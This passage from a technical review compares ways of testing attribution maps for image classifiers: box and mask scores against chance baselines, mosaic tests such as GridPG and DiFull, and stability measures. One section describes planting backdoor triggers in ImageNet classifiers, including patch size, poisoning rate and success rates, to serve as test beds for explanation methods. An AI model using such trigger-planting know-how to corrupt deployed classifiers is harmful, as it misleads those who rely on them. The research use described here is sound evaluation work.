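| 0.9 all over the object, 1 on a single background pixel, 0 elsewhere | Miss | Almost 1 | Hit (IoU 1) |
| The same value everywhere | Hit 20% of the time, if ties are broken at random | 0.20 | Miss (IoU 0.20) |

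Grad-CAM's results on Swin-B, 1.00 for the highest pixel and 0.51 for attribution share, resemble the first row.

### What a map scores without a classifier

If an object's box fills 60% of the image, a uniform map has an attribution share of 0.60, so a method that scores 0.65 has shown very little. One can rescale the score so that the uniform map gets 0 and a perfect map gets 1:

gain over chance = (score − target area) / (1 − target area)

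The score of 0.65 then becomes 0.125. If the target were a mask filling 20% of the image, the same 0.65 would become 0.56.

Published figures for the size of ImageNet boxes vary. Russakovsky and colleagues gave 35.8% of the image for the average class, while *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) found that objects occupy about half the image on average. The boxes in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues covered 59%. Image preparation could explain part of the difference. A common procedure shrinks the photograph to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224, which removes 23% of a square image. A box that fills 46% of the original image and lies entirely inside the crop fills 60% of the cropped one. Experimenters therefore need to calculate the chance level on the images they used.

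A program can also be counted as correct on box overlap without using the attribution map. If it always returns the whole frame as its box, its IoU is the fraction of the frame that the object's box fills, so it is correct whenever that fraction is at least half.

A map that is bright in the centre and fades outwards is a harder control to beat than a uniform map. Fatima and colleagues plotted the centres of the validation boxes and found that most were near the middle of the image and very few were in the corners.

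### What the comparisons found

Zhang and colleagues included such a control in 2016: a method that always points at the centre of the image. They ran the pointing game on two collections of everyday photographs, VOC07 (4,952 test images) and COCO (40,137 validation images), because many of these show several kinds of object. The classifiers were ImageNet networks with a retrained output layer. Box overlap they measured on about 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The results for one network, GoogleNet, were:

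| Method | Pointing game, VOC07 (%) | Pointing game, difficult VOC07 images (%) | Box overlap, ImageNet (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | Not tested |
| Plain gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 42.2 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 51.9 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 79.3 | 60.4 | 61.3 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 85.1 | 72.3 | 43.0 |

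CAM (class activation mapping), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, weights the last feature maps by the classifier's output weights. The contrastive method subtracts a map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which cancels what the two maps share.

Always pointing at the centre of the image was right 69.5% of the time on VOC07, so using the classifier gained most methods only about ten points. LRP, tested on an older network, scored 68.1%, below the centre baseline. Scores differed much more on the difficult images, where the object fills less than a quarter of the frame and another class is present. The contrastive method was clearly the best on these images but came close to last on box overlap. Zhang and colleagues explain that it usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough to win the pointing game but doesn't fill a box.

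Researchers who wanted to find objects without paying for hand-drawn boxes saw this tendency as a defect. Between 2016 and 2019 they proposed ways to train or modify a classifier so that its CAM maps would cover the whole object, for instance by hiding parts of the training images. Reported localisation accuracy on ImageNet, which also required the right class, rose from 43.6% to 48.7%.

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) found that most of this progress disappeared under equal conditions. Earlier papers had chosen their settings in different ways, some by looking at results on the test images. Many had also fixed the threshold for drawing the box, which favours methods that work well at that threshold. Choe and colleagues gave CAM and five later methods the same ten box-annotated images per class for tuning, tried 30 random settings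 of each method on three networks, and used the best threshold for each. On ImageNet, CAM averaged 63.5%, the later methods ranged from 62.1% to 63.8%, and the centred blob scored 52.5%.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) repeated their comparison in a longer study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, using a revised measure that averages over IoU cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. CAM scored 62.4%, the best of the five later methods scored 62.6%, and the blob scored 48.9%. CAM's lead over the blob is many times larger than any later method's lead over CAM.

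In the 2020 comparison, Choe and colleagues also trained a network directly on the ten annotated images per class to predict where the object is. It scored 66.3%, more than CAM or any of its successors, even though it did not explain a classifier. The method that best locates objects therefore needn't reveal anything about how another network classifies them.

The five later methods alter the classifier, so their scores can't be used to compare ways of explaining one fixed network. The longer study includes such a comparison, on 100 classes from OpenImages, a different photograph collection. It used pixel average precision, which averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the fraction of highlighted pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the fraction of the object's pixels that the map highlights. On ResNet-50, CAM scored 58.7, integrated gradients 56.7, the plain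 gradient 53.7 and guided backpropagation 52.7. SmoothGrad scored 39.6, below the centred blob's 46.7.

Overlap scores can also rise because a method draws better outlines. In *Region-CAM*, Cai and Abhayaratne (2025) add up positive gradients from several layers of a network, then average the result within superpixels made by clustering the network's features. On ImageNet, the gradient map alone got both class and box right for 43.1% of images, and averaging raised this to 51.7%. They note that the superpixel boundaries are the same for every class. The superpixels therefore add information about shapes in the photograph, but all the evidence about the class comes from the gradients. The ranking of methods can also depend on how the threshold is handled. LayerCAM, a variant that uses earlier layers, beat Grad-CAM++ by 47.2% to 45.4% in the originally published results, but lost by 27.3% to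 28.9% when Cai and Abhayaratne averaged over all thresholds.

The newest scores come from the 2026 comparison that introduced Reveal-IG. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* gives the attribution share inside ImageNet-S masks, leaving out images whose mask covers 2% of the frame or less. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| Method | ResNet-50 (879 images) | ViT-B/16 (914 images) |
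|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.488 ± 0.018 | 0.421 ± 0.017 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.505 ± 0.017 | 0.444 ± 0.016 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.518 ± 0.018 | 0.471 ± 0.016 |
| Blur-IG | 0.566 ± 0.017 | 0.524 ± 0.015 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.567 ± 0.016 | 0.528 ± 0.016 |
| Guided IG | 0.579 ± 0.016 | 0.514 ± 0.015 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.596 ± 0.015 | 0.555 ± 0.015 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 0.614 ± 0.016 | 0.536 ± 0.016 |

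Integrated Decision Gradients scores highest on ResNet-50 and Reveal-IG on the vision transformer, but on both networks the intervals of the top two methods overlap. This overlap doesn't prove a tie, because every method explained the same photographs and much of each interval reflects differences between photographs, which would cancel out in an image-by-image comparison. The gap between the plain gradient and the top methods is far too wide to be sampling error. SmoothGrad did worse than the plain gradient on OpenImages but does clearly better here.

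The table doesn't include a uniform map or a centred blob as a baseline, so it doesn't show how much of a score like 0.6 comes from the size and position of the objects. A random map scored 0.18 in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, which also used ImageNet-S masks but a different sample of images. If the chance level is similar here, all eight methods are well above it. A centred blob would probably score higher than a random map, so it would be the most useful baseline to add.

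### Is the object the right answer?

Choe and colleagues show that even a perfect classifier can score the background higher than parts of the object as evidence for a class. Suppose 80% of all water patches in a photograph collection come from pictures of ducks, but only 50% of the patches showing webbed feet do, because geese and gulls have them too. A classifier that judges each patch correctly gives water 0.8 and feet 0.5 as evidence for "duck", so any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Choe and colleagues prove that a threshold can recover the object exactly only if every part of the object is at least as strong a sign of the class as everything in the background.

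*Noise or Signal* measured how much classifiers depend on the background, using ImageNet-9, a set of 4,050 test images in nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. It cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. A standard ResNet-50 was right 82.3% of the time when the new background came from the same class and 76.3% when it came from a random one. Across five ImageNet-trained networks, this gap was between 6 and 14 percentage points. The comparison with same-class backgrounds is important because cutting and pasting itself lowers accuracy; ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the untouched photographs.

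Networks trained only on the nine broad classes depended more on the background. For 35% of the images, one of these networks needed the background to classify the image correctly. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network name the background's class instead of the object's.

A classifier can also use other objects in the picture as evidence. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the map for "sink" peaked on the tap and the map for "skis" peaked on the ski poles. They counted these as failures, but if sinks in the training images always had taps, the classifier may really be using the tap to identify the sink.

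*Salient ImageNet* (2021) looked for such cues systematically. For individual neurons near the output of a network, it showed workers the five images that activated each neuron most and asked whether the highlighted pattern was part of the object ("core") or something else ("spurious"). *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended this to all 1,000 classes, with five neurons per class. Workers judged 4,370 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs to be core and 630 to be spurious. They found at least one spurious cue in 357 classes, and judged all five to be spurious in 15 classes.

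The neurons came from a network trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to its input, and this training may inflate the count. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (2022) found that such training makes ResNets use the background more. However, *Spurious Features Everywhere* reports that cues found in such a network carry over to ordinary ones. It collected real photographs that show the cue without the object, and these cues heavily influenced every network trained only on ImageNet-1K.

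Classifiers rely on background much more for some classes than for others. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) collected masks for 15 classes with especially strong spurious cues. Objects in these classes are smaller and less centred than in RIVAL10, a set of ten easier ImageNet-based classes, and classifiers relied far more on spurious features. Fatima and colleagues found that a network often recognises classes such as snorkel, volleyball and gondola after the object is removed, but can't do so for several dog breeds.

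Fatima and colleagues also varied the size of the object directly. They cut out each object's box, filled the hole, and pasted the object back at the centre of either its own background or a random one. ResNet-50's accuracy was:

| Size of the pasted object | Own background | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the image | 65.9% | 46.6% |
| A sixteenth of the image | 38.6% | 8.7% |

These collages look unnatural, and shrinking an object removes detail, so the exact figures don't apply to ordinary photographs. The results still suggest a trade-off for localisation benchmarks. The classifier probably uses the object when it is large and central, but a uniform map or a blob also scores well on those images. These control maps score badly when the object is small and near the edge, but the classifier is then more likely to be using something else.

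### What a box score can support

One defence of box scores is that the object carries most of the evidence on average, and much of the same data supports this. ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.3% of ImageNet-9 images when the objects were on random backgrounds, but only 17.8% when it saw the background alone, where guessing would give 11.1%. The workers for *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* judged 87% of the cues to be core. Every method in a comparison also explains the same classifier, so a large difference between two methods can't come from the classifier's behaviour alone.

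The reply works better for large differences in score than for small ones. Suppose we agreed on how to divide the credit, and a fraction s of the classifier's evidence lay on the object. The method with the higher attribution share would then be nearer the truth only if s were above the midpoint of the two scores. On ResNet-50, the plain gradient scored 0.488 and Integrated Decision Gradients 0.614, so the second is nearer if s is above 0.551. That is plausible, although accuracy on pasted images doesn't translate directly into a share of the evidence. For two methods that score 0.90 and 0.95, s would have to be above 0.925, which is much less plausible for a network that also uses backgrounds. As scores approach 1, a further gain may well mean that a method has begun to leave out background evidence the classifier uses. Even a method with exactly the right average share could put the attribution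 in the wrong places within each image.

A high box score therefore supports the claim that one method's maps concentrate more on the labelled object than another method's maps or a centred blob, for these images and this network. A score below the blob's is a reason to distrust a method if the classifier is known to recognise those objects on unfamiliar backgrounds. Ranking good methods by small differences in score requires images where the experimenter knows the right region in advance, such as mosaics and images with planted triggers.

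## Can one build images in which the right region is known?

An experimenter who assembles the test image decides what it shows and where. The simplest method is to put photographs of different classes side by side, so that only one of them should matter much for any given class. Stricter methods also change the classifier, either by cutting some of its connections or by training it to respond to a patch planted in the image.

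### The grid pointing game

The grid pointing game (GridPG), introduced in 2021, tests attribution methods on mosaics of four photographs, arranged two by two, each from a different class. If each photograph is 224 by 224 pixels, the mosaic is 448 by 448. The experimenter makes a map for one of the four classes, say "goldfish", and calculates the goldfish cell's attribution share by dividing the positive attribution in that cell by the total positive attribution in all four cells.

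If the goldfish cell holds 30 units of positive attribution and the other cells hold 10, 5 and 5, the score is 30/50 = 0.6. A uniform map scores 0.25, so the gain over chance is (0.6 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.47. Rao and colleagues give a score of 0 to a map with no positive attribution.

GridPG avoids two problems of scoring against boxes. The target cell contains a whole photograph, so a map isn't penalised for highlighting the snow behind a snowmobile. The size and position of the objects don't matter either. An edge detector's output or a centred blob is the same map for all four classes, so its four scores add up to 1 and average 0.25, well below the 0.61 that a random pixel scores in the box test by Nishankar and colleagues. GridPG therefore measures mainly whether a map changes with the class. It doesn't measure precision within the photograph, since a map that filled the goldfish cell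 evenly, including the gravel, would score 1.

Rao and colleagues built their mosaics from validation images that the classifier assigned to a class with a probability of at least 0.99. They arranged 2,000 such images in 500 mosaics and used each method to make one map per cell. A convolutional network can process the larger image because it applies the same filters everywhere. In this set-up, it scores each class at every position and averages the scores into one logit per class.

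### Evidence in the neighbouring cell

Rao and colleagues set the threshold high so that no photograph would contain much evidence for its neighbours' classes. But a high probability doesn't guarantee this. A photograph of a beagle can reach a probability of 0.99 while its logit for "English foxhound" is only about 4.6 below its logit for "beagle".

Suppose the four cells of a mosaic would individually give foxhound logits of 20 (the foxhound), 14 (the beagle), 0 and 0. Ignoring effects at the seams, the mosaic's logit is their average, 8.5, and the beagle contributes 14/34 of it, or 41%. A map that divided the credit in these proportions would score 0.59 on GridPG, while a map that gave the beagle no credit would score 1.

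Rao and colleagues show a real case with two dogs of different breeds in opposite corners. The classifier recognises each dog correctly on its own, but the occlusion map for one dog highlights both. They also sorted all the maps by score and found that in the worst ones, Grad-CAM and input times gradient often highlighted features in other cells that fitted the target class. Rao and colleagues concede that the classifier may really use those features.

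The score also depends on how the classifier was trained, even if the attribution method stays the same. *How to Probe* (2025) trained the final classification layer of pre-trained networks with either binary cross-entropy or the usual cross-entropy. On ordinary ResNet-50s pre-trained without class labels, LRP, integrated gradients and LIME had higher GridPG scores with binary cross-entropy. A likely reason is that binary cross-entropy is computed separately for each class, so training pushes the foxhound logit down on a photograph of a beagle, whereas the usual loss requires only that the beagle logit be higher than the foxhound logit. If so, much of the improvement comes from a classifier that keeps its classes further apart.

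### Cutting the connections

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) rules out evidence from neighbouring cells by cutting the connections that carry it. In its DiFull setting (for "fully disconnect"), each of the four photographs goes through the convolutional layers separately, and each result goes to its own copy of the final classification layers. The logit for the top-left photograph then depends only on the top-left cell, so any attribution elsewhere must be wrong. Blanking out the other cells would not guarantee this, because a network can respond to the shape and position of a blank area.

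In DiFull's mosaics, the top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, say goldfish, but each copy of the classification layers receives only one of them. A method that highlights goldfish wherever they appear, regardless of what the classifier uses, will wrongly mark both.

DiPart is a less artificial version that sends the whole mosaic through the convolutional layers and separates the cells only afterwards. Each position in the last feature map responds to an area of the image around it, so pixels just across a seam can still have some influence. Rao and colleagues found very similar results for the two settings.

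Their 2022 study used VGG11 and ResNet-18, two fairly small convolutional networks. The later study concentrates on VGG19 and ResNet-152 and finds the same trends on seven networks in all. For DiFull and DiPart it scores only the two corners with the repeated class, so 2,000 maps per method required 1,000 mosaics for each setting. The table gives the results at the layer where researchers usually apply each method:

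| Method | Usual layer | GridPG | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation | Input image | Near chance | Near perfect |
| LRP, mainly with the z-plus rule | Input image | High | Near perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Last convolutional layer | High | Lower, because it marks both copies of the class |
| Occlusion | Input image | Good on about half the mosaics | Near perfect |
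| RISE | Input image | Poor | Poor |

Grad-CAM scores high on GridPG partly because it has an easier task, explaining only the end of the network. Integrated gradients does about as well when applied at the same layer. LRP's high score depends on which rule it uses, and settings that give little extra weight to positive contributions do poorly when attributions are computed at the input.

The gradient-based methods score near chance on GridPG, but their maps may still contain information about the class. Suppose the target cell has a total positive attribution of 60 and a total negative attribution of −45, while each of the other three cells has 55 and −55. The net attribution is 15 in the target cell and 0 elsewhere, which is exactly right. But GridPG counts only the positive values, so the score is 60/225 = 0.27. Something like this seems to happen in practice, because blurring an integrated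 gradients map, which lets neighbouring values cancel, raises its score considerably.

### What a DiFull score can show

The gradient-based methods get near-perfect DiFull scores because no connection leads from the other cells to the logit. The derivative for every pixel in those cells is therefore exactly zero, and so is any product or average of these derivatives. Occlusion also passes, because covering part of a disconnected cell does not change the logit.

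Grad-CAM fails because it gives each feature map a single weight. Suppose one feature map has the value 4 in both goldfish cells and 0 in the others. The gradient is 0.8 in the connected cell and 0 in the other three. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to 0.2 and multiplies the whole feature map by this average, so each goldfish gets 0.8 and the score is 0.5. LayerCAM weights each position by its own gradient, so it gives 3.2 to the connected goldfish and 0 to the other.

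How far this counts against Grad-CAM depends on the network. An ordinary ResNet averages its last feature maps over all positions, so the gradient at that layer is the same at every position and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. A second goldfish contributes to the logit there, and Grad-CAM correctly marks it. The failure is more worrying for networks such as VGG19, in which the gradient at the last convolutional layer varies with position. Rao and colleagues suggest that the failure could also matter if a model has learned to base its decisions on one fixed part of the image.

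RISE does poorly for a different reason. It hides random areas together, so irrelevant pixels get some of the credit whenever a mask shows them alongside relevant ones. Using more masks doesn't seem to help. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 and got similar results with 6,000 in a smaller set of experiments. The measure may be part of the problem. As the goldfish example with two patches showed, RISE gives an irrelevant input the classifier's average score, not zero. If pixels in the target cell get 0.6 and those in the other three cells get an average score of 0.5, the target's share is 0.6 / (0.6 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.29, even though RISE has ranked the cells correctly. Any measure based on shares will make RISE look bad unless the experimenter first subtracts the average score.

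Rao and colleagues call good localisation on DiFull necessary but not sufficient for a good attribution method. The test shows which cells cannot matter, but not which pixels matter inside the connected cell. Random noise confined to that cell would score 1, as would a map that highlighted the gravel there when the classifier was using the fish.

A method with a perfect score may lose it when the network is rewritten, even if the network's output stays the same. In a supplement, Rao and colleagues insert a layer with two extra neurons that add up all the activity from the disconnected cells, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign. The two cancel in the next layer, so the output is unchanged for every image. Suppose a neuron in that next layer receives 2 from the connected cell, 50 from the plus neuron and −50 from the minus neuron. The z-plus rule leaves out the −50 and sends 50/52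 of the relevance, or 96%, to cells that have no effect on the output. LRP-0 would send back equal positive and negative amounts, which would cancel. Training is unlikely to produce this structure by accident, but the example shows that, unlike the plain gradient's, LRP's good result with z-plus is not guaranteed.

### Mosaics for vision transformers

The studies by Rao and colleagues covered only convolutional networks. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, have since run GridPG on vision transformers, next to the ordinary test of attribution share inside ImageNet boxes. Two of their four standard networks are a ViT-B/16 trained with labels and a DINO transformer, which learns its features without labels. The scores are percentages:

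| Method | GridPG, ViT-B/16 | Box share, ViT-B/16 | GridPG, DINO | Box share, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 32.7 | 55.3 | 33.3 | 70.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 56.0 | 33.1 | 70.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.9 | 58.5 | 37.0 | 72.2 |
| LeGrad | 47.7 | 80.1 | 29.0 | 82.3 |
| Chefer-LRP | 55.0 | 80.8 | 50.0 | 81.6 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 60.8 | 37.5 | 76.0 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 78.6 | 51.3 | 83.4 |

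LeGrad sums gradients with respect to the attention maps of all layers, and Chefer-LRP combines relevance with attention. DAVE, the method the paper proposes, has the highest GridPG score on all four networks.

On DINO, LeGrad ranks second on boxes but last on mosaics, where it scores only four points above chance. Most likely, its maps locate objects well but barely depend on which class the experimenter asks about. A photograph with one object would never reveal that weakness. AttnLRP shows nearly the opposite pattern on ViT-B/16, where it ranks second on mosaics but has a box share only slightly above that of integrated gradients.

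GridPG scores also depend on the network, so scores from different networks can't be used to rank methods. Input times gradient scores 32.7 on the ordinary ViT-B/16, but Wróbel and colleagues report 55.7 on a B-cos transformer, a type of network designed to make its computations easier to explain. That is higher than LeGrad's score on the ordinary transformer.

### Planted triggers

A trigger, also called a trojan or backdoor, is a pattern that someone has trained a classifier to respond to with a particular answer. Adding one to an image that otherwise looks fairly normal gives the prediction a known cause, so one can test whether the attribution map highlights the trigger. In an early version of this test, *What Do You See?* (2020) varied the triggers' size, position, colour and texture, and found that only one of seven methods could identify whole triggers with high confidence.

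Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted triggers in ImageNet classifiers. For each patch trigger, they pasted a 64-by-64-pixel picture at a random position into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label. They varied the colours and blurred the edges so that the network couldn't just learn to detect a sharp border. After two passes through the training set, the network classified 95.8% of validation images as "bullfrog" when a smiley face was pasted in, and 93.3% as "albatross" when a clownfish was. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

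They then ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images with patches, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG19. They scored each map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. As a control they used an edge detector, and only occlusion consistently beat it. The plain gradient, LIME and three other perturbation-based methods did somewhat better than the edge detector on average, but integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP did not.

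The correlation measure probably exaggerates this result, which looks severe because the patch is large and almost completely determines the answer. The patch covers 8% of the image. A map that spread all its attribution evenly over a tenth of the patch's pixels would have a correlation of only 0.30 with the mask, though its attribution share would be a perfect 1. If positive and negative values alternate inside the patch, the correlation can be close to zero however large the values are. The measure favours occlusion, which produces smooth areas because it moves a solid square across the image.

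The mask may also mark the wrong region for some triggers. Two of the four patches that Casper and colleagues planted work on only one class each. A green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan, and a strawberry makes it label a red wolf as a goose. To limit each patch to one class, they also showed the network the same patches on other classes with the correct labels. The network therefore has to use the wallet as well as the star, and a faithful map might mark both. Even with the smiley face, the network may rely on the eyes alone.

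### A different test and a different ranking

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses each photograph both with and without the trigger. Its benchmark, BackX, makes a map for the planted class and replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean photograph. If the map is good, this removes the trigger and the classifier stops predicting the planted class. The attack success rate measures how often the classifier still predicts that class, so lower is better. Trigger recall is the fraction of the trigger's pixels that BackX has replaced. For a trigger covering 5% of the image, a random map would reach a recall of about 0.05 when 5% of the pixels are replaced.

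BackX also measures how much of the trigger's effect on the logit remains:

remaining effect = (S(repaired) − S(clean)) / (S(with trigger) − S(clean))

If the logit for "bullfrog" is 5 on the clean photograph, 18 with the trigger and 9 after the repair, the remaining effect is 4/13, or 31%. Subtracting the clean logit matters because the trigger causes only the rise from 5 to 18. Yang and colleagues also check whether the logit of the original class recovers. Otherwise a method could score well by finding pixels that disrupt the planted class but aren't part of the trigger.

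They tested nine methods on ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet and two collections of small images, with a half-transparent watermark as the main trigger. Gradient-based methods, along with integrated gradients and its variants, generally did better than Grad-CAM and FullGrad (which adds gradients from the biases). SmoothGrad and a variant of integrated gradients located the important pixels best. On GridPG, Grad-CAM had done far better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

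The two rankings can both be right. Each cell of Grad-CAM's map covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is fine enough to choose between four whole photographs but too coarse to trace a watermark. Yang and colleagues also gave each family of methods its own settings, based largely on what had worked best for it in earlier runs of the benchmark. For example, they compared absolute values for gradient-based methods, and they explained probabilities with Grad-CAM but logits with the others.

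BackX provides no evidence for or against occlusion's success with the patches, because Yang and colleagues left out all the established perturbation-based methods as unreliable and computationally demanding. They also excluded LRP and DeepLIFT for breaking the axioms. This seems a pity, because a benchmark with a known answer could have tested whether breaking those axioms makes a map worse in practice.

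### From built images to ordinary photographs

Mosaics are unnatural, but they test a common situation. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class, such as a computer mouse with its keyboard, and a map that can't tell the classes apart will be misleading there too. A method that scores near chance on GridPG with DINO should therefore not be used to explain why DINO scored one object's class above another's in a photograph. A high score is weaker evidence that a method can be used for this, because the mosaics contain only images classified with a probability of at least 0.99. That excludes photographs on which the classifier is less confident, which are often the ones people want explained.

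The main difficulty with triggers is that the association is unusually strong. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that finding a trigger may be much easier than finding a fault that arose naturally. But in BackX, making the watermark more visible didn't make it easier to locate, so a method that fails on triggers may not fail on subtler associations. Occlusion's success may also be specific to compact patches. Casper and colleagues note that it has trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features. The goldfish example with two patches shows why sets are difficult, since removing either patch alone changes nothing.

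Models can also learn trigger-like shortcuts that nobody planted, which Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call "natural trojans" in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme. For example, a model might always associate cows with grass. They found that attackers can potentially exploit such shortcuts like deliberate triggers. This makes trigger tests relevant to ordinary classifiers, but a meadow is larger than a trigger patch and has a less clear outline, so a method could be good at finding one and bad at finding the other.

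Some of the triggers that Casper and colleagues planted are closer to this natural case. They relabelled photographs that already contained a fork as "cicada", and did the same with apples, sandwiches and doughnuts, without pasting anything in. These triggers worked on only 31% to 43% of validation images, compared with 92% to 98% for the patches. Casper and colleagues ran the attribution methods only on the patches. Testing the methods on photographs where the fork produces "cicada" would show whether occlusion still performs best when the cause is an ordinary object in its usual place.

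## How is stability under ordinary image changes measured?

The localisation scores described so far each use a single map. A stability test compares the maps for an image and a slightly altered copy, so it needs no target region. The experimenter has to choose how to alter the image, how to measure the difference between the maps, and which pairs of images to compare.

### How far the map moves

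Treat each map as a list of numbers, and let ‖v‖ stand for the length of a list v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the map by the change in the image, and look for the largest ratio among nearby images x̃:

local Lipschitz estimate = max ‖A(x̃) − A(x)‖ / ‖x̃ − x‖

The search is slow because every candidate image needs a new map. It was therefore limited to 200 evaluations per image for most methods, and to only a few images at ImageNet's usual resolution. For one of these images, a ResNet gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after it. The two photographs looked almost identical, but their plain gradient maps were very different.

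Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division and take the largest change in the map among images within a distance r:

max-sensitivity = max ‖A(x̃) − A(x)‖, for ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ r

Their reason is that the Lipschitz ratio can be infinite. The function f from earlier, min(x1 + x2, 1), has a gradient of (1, 1) just below the line x1 + x2 = 1 and (0, 0) just above it. Two inputs 0.01 apart on either side of the line have gradients 1.41 apart, which gives a ratio of 141. As the inputs move closer together, the ratio grows without limit, but the max-sensitivity stays at 1.41. ReLU networks have many boundaries like this, where the gradient jumps.

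In practice, experimenters often estimate both maxima from random samples, and the two measures can then differ only by a constant factor. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, added uniform noise of up to 0.1 per value to 100 ImageNet images, 50 times each. With 150,528 values per image, such noise almost always has a length of about 22.4, so the Lipschitz estimate, which divides by that length, is just a rescaled max-sensitivity. Apart from rounding, the max-sensitivities they report for six methods on ResNet101 are about 22 times the Lipschitz estimates. Fifty random samples also reveal little about the most damaging small change, which takes a deliberate attack to find.

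Both measures depend on the scale of the map. Doubling every attribution doubles the score, though the heatmap looks the same. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore use the relative change in the map, and divide it by one of three quantities D:

relative instability = max ‖(A(x̃) − A(x)) / A(x)‖ / D

The division inside the bars is done entry by entry. D is the relative change in the image for relative input stability, the relative change in a hidden layer's activity for relative representation stability, and the plain change in the logits for relative output stability. Despite the names, a higher value means a less stable map. If the map changes by 30% while the image changes by 2%, the hidden layer changes by 15% and the logits change by 0.5, the three scores are 15, 2 and 0.6. The map has changed 15 times as much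 as the image, but only twice as much as the hidden layer.

When the change in a map is divided by the original map entry by entry, pixels with values near zero can dominate the result. A pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.011 has a relative change of 10, while one that goes from 1 to 1.5 has a relative change of 0.5. Myana and colleagues avoid this by dividing the length of the whole change by the length of the whole map, but they still call the measure relative input stability.

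In the paper that introduced ERIG, correcting for scale greatly reduces the method's measured advantage over integrated gradients. ERIG is a variant of integrated gradients that shares out each step's rise in the output using softmax weights based on squared gradients. On ResNet101, its max-sensitivity was 0.000086, compared with 0.687 for integrated gradients, about an 8,000-fold improvement. On relative input stability, which corrects for scale, the scores were 1.07 and 30.3, about a 28-fold improvement.

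### Comparing the pattern

Other measures compare the patterns in two maps and ignore their overall scale. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) averages three such measures into one composite score.

The first is structural similarity (SSIM), which engineers devised for judging image quality. After rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1, the program compares the maps in windows of 11 by 11 pixels:

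SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

Here μ is a window's mean, σ² is its variance, and σ₁₂ is the covariance between the two windows. The constants c₁ = 0.0001 and c₂ = 0.0009 prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1.

The second is Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the values in each map and correlates the ranks. It runs from −1 to 1, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale it to run from 0 to 1, so unrelated maps score 0.5. The third is top-k overlap, also known as the Jaccard index. It takes the positions of the k highest values in each map (here 100) and divides the number of positions in both sets by the number in at least one. Two maps that share 50 of their top 100 positions score 50/150 = 0.33.

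The composite can be fairly high for unrelated maps. If two windows have the same mean and contain faint, unrelated speckle with a standard deviation of 0.01, their covariance is 0 and their SSIM is 0.0009 / (0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.0009) = 0.82. A speckled map with a few extreme peaks looks like this almost everywhere once the program has rescaled it. Two unrelated maps of this kind would get a composite of about (0.82 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.44.

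### When the prediction changes

Noise might change the prediction from "beagle" to "English foxhound". If the experimenter always explains the predicted class, the maps for the original and noisy images explain different classes and ought to differ. Even if both maps explain "beagle", they may differ for good reason. If the noise hides the dog's ears and so lowers the beagle logit, a faithful map should give the ears less attribution, but a stability test would count this correct change as a fault.

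Many studies therefore compare only pairs of images with the same predicted class, and some report the retention rate, the percentage of pairs that pass this filter. The filter is rather coarse, since a pair can still pass if the probability of "beagle" drops from 0.95 to 0.40. The network's internal behaviour can also change while the class stays the same. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network on two-dimensional data and moved some points slightly. All the moved points kept their predicted class, but the hidden-layer activity for some of them came to resemble that of the other class. This is why they measure changes in the hidden layer.

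Filtering also changes which images the score covers. If only 30% of pairs remain after filtering for a rotation, the score covers only those pairs, which are probably images the classifier was sure about. Filtering for noise may leave a different set. Scores for two methods on the same network and alteration remain comparable, because both use the same pairs.

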